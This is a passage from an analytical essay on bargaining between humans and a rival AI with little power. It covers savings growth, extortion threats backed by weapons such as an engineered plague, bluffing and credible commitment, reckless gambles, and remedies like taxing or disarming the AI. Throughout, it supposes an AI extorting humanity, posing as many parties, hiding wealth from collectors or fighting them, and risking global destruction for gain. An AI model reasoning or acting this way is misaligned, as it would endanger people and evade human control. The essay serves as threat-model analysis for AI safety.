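The advantage stays one-time only if people reinvest all the returns on their savings. If the humans' fund and the AI's savings both grow at 5% a year, their ratio stays the same. But if people spend half of the fund's returns each year, the fund grows at only 2.5%, and the AI's savings match it in about 95 years. Humans could still do well if all the available resources had owners long before then.

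### Threats from a party with little to lose

A small party may be able to gain even more without fighting. In Garfinkel and Skaperdas's model, rivals who settle each get what they could expect from a war plus half of what the settlement saves. An AI with a 1% chance of winning a war that would destroy nine tenths of all output could expect 0.1% of output from fighting. Half of the saving adds another 45%, so the AI would get about 45% of output and humans about 55%. If war would destroy only a tenth of output, the AI would get about 6%.

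The AI would get much less if each side's share roughly matched its chance of winning. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* follows Fearon in expecting such settlements, which would leave the AI with 1%. The AI's share under an equal split of the saving also depends on how many parties are bargaining. If it faced ninety-nine human groups, each as strong as itself, and all the parties split the saving equally, it would again get 1%. Humans would then do better by bargaining separately, and the AI would do better if it could pass itself off as many parties.

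The 45% figure also requires that an AI with 1% of the power can cause a war that destroys nine tenths of output. An engineered plague might make that possible, but an ordinary small army would not. As with vacuum decay, humans would have to watch for such weapons everywhere, no matter how small the rival is.

Even an AI with such a weapon might be bluffing, because carrying out the threat would hurt the AI too. If total output is 100 and humans refuse to pay, the AI can expect only 0.1 from war but may be able to keep 1 by backing down. The threat is more believable if the AI can commit in advance to carrying it out, expects to make more threats later, or wants its rivals to have less.

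Humans would get 55 if they paid, 99 if they refused and the AI was bluffing, and about 10 if they refused and it carried out the threat. Considering this threat alone, they would do better to refuse if they thought the AI was less than about 50% likely to carry it out. But paying once may encourage others. If a second AI then made the same demand, humans would be left with about 30.

A known policy of refusing every threat might deter most rivals from making them. *Factors of extortion scenarios* cautions that reputation can help either side when the parties expect to meet again. Humans who refuse show that threats against them don't work, but an AI that carries out a threat shows future victims that its threats are credible. It can be hard to tell a threat from a hard bargain, because in both cases the two sides do better if they agree on a payment than if they don't.

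Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* warns that threats may be hard to prevent, and that if rivals carried them out, the future could lose much of its value or even become worse than nothing. People who care about many things, such as avoiding pain and extinction, can be threatened in many ways. The safe Pareto improvements described earlier could make failed threats less destructive without giving either side more bargaining power. But the Center on Long-Term Risk warns that AI systems, or the people supervising them, might first lock in commitments that rule these out.

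A small party can also put everyone at risk without making any threats. For example, a project might double an AI's wealth from 1 to 2 but carry a 10% risk of destroying everything. The AI's expected wealth would rise to 1.8, so it would go ahead if it cared only about expected wealth. Humans would bear nearly all of the expected loss. They could take the same kind of risk themselves, but that would only make the world more dangerous.

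### What the remedies would cost

As an extreme way to protect human bodies, Christiano considers putting some people into storage and reviving them once it is safe. Their AI systems could then compete without having to keep a living population safe. He thinks this could work but almost certainly won't be necessary, and that most people would be very unhappy with a world that required it. The people in storage would have to trust their AI systems completely, since they couldn't correct a mistake until they woke up.

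He also suggests that a majority could tax savers to recover the influence it loses by spending on the present. The tax would have to take about 90% of what the AI in the earlier example saved to return it to 1% of long-run savings. A general tax on saving would also fall on patient humans, including those who most wanted to protect the future. A tax on AI systems alone would avoid this, but only if tax collectors could find the AI's wealth and tell which owners were acting for it. An AI facing a 90% tax would have a strong reason to hide its wealth or fight the collectors.

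Wittenberg's results suggest that humans could also reduce the waste by making property more secure or by keeping their rival very weak. In the basic model, cutting the AI's starting share from 1% to 0.01% reduces arms spending from 10% of all resources to 1% and leaves humans with 98 units instead of 81.

A majority that acted together could probably do either at a reasonable price. Humans who start with 99 units lose 18 in the contest, so any protection that costs less than 18 is worth buying. But if they are 99 separate owners, each loses only about 0.18, and none would pay alone for a defence that costs 5 units. They would need to share the cost, and that would give someone the power to collect the payments.

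A coalition that could tax or disarm an AI with 1% of the world's wealth could do the same to a group of humans with 1%. Forethought warns of a "tyranny of the majority" that blocks trade or bans what a minority values most. It compares this to laws against MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which a hedonist might see as a ban on the best goods anyone can buy.
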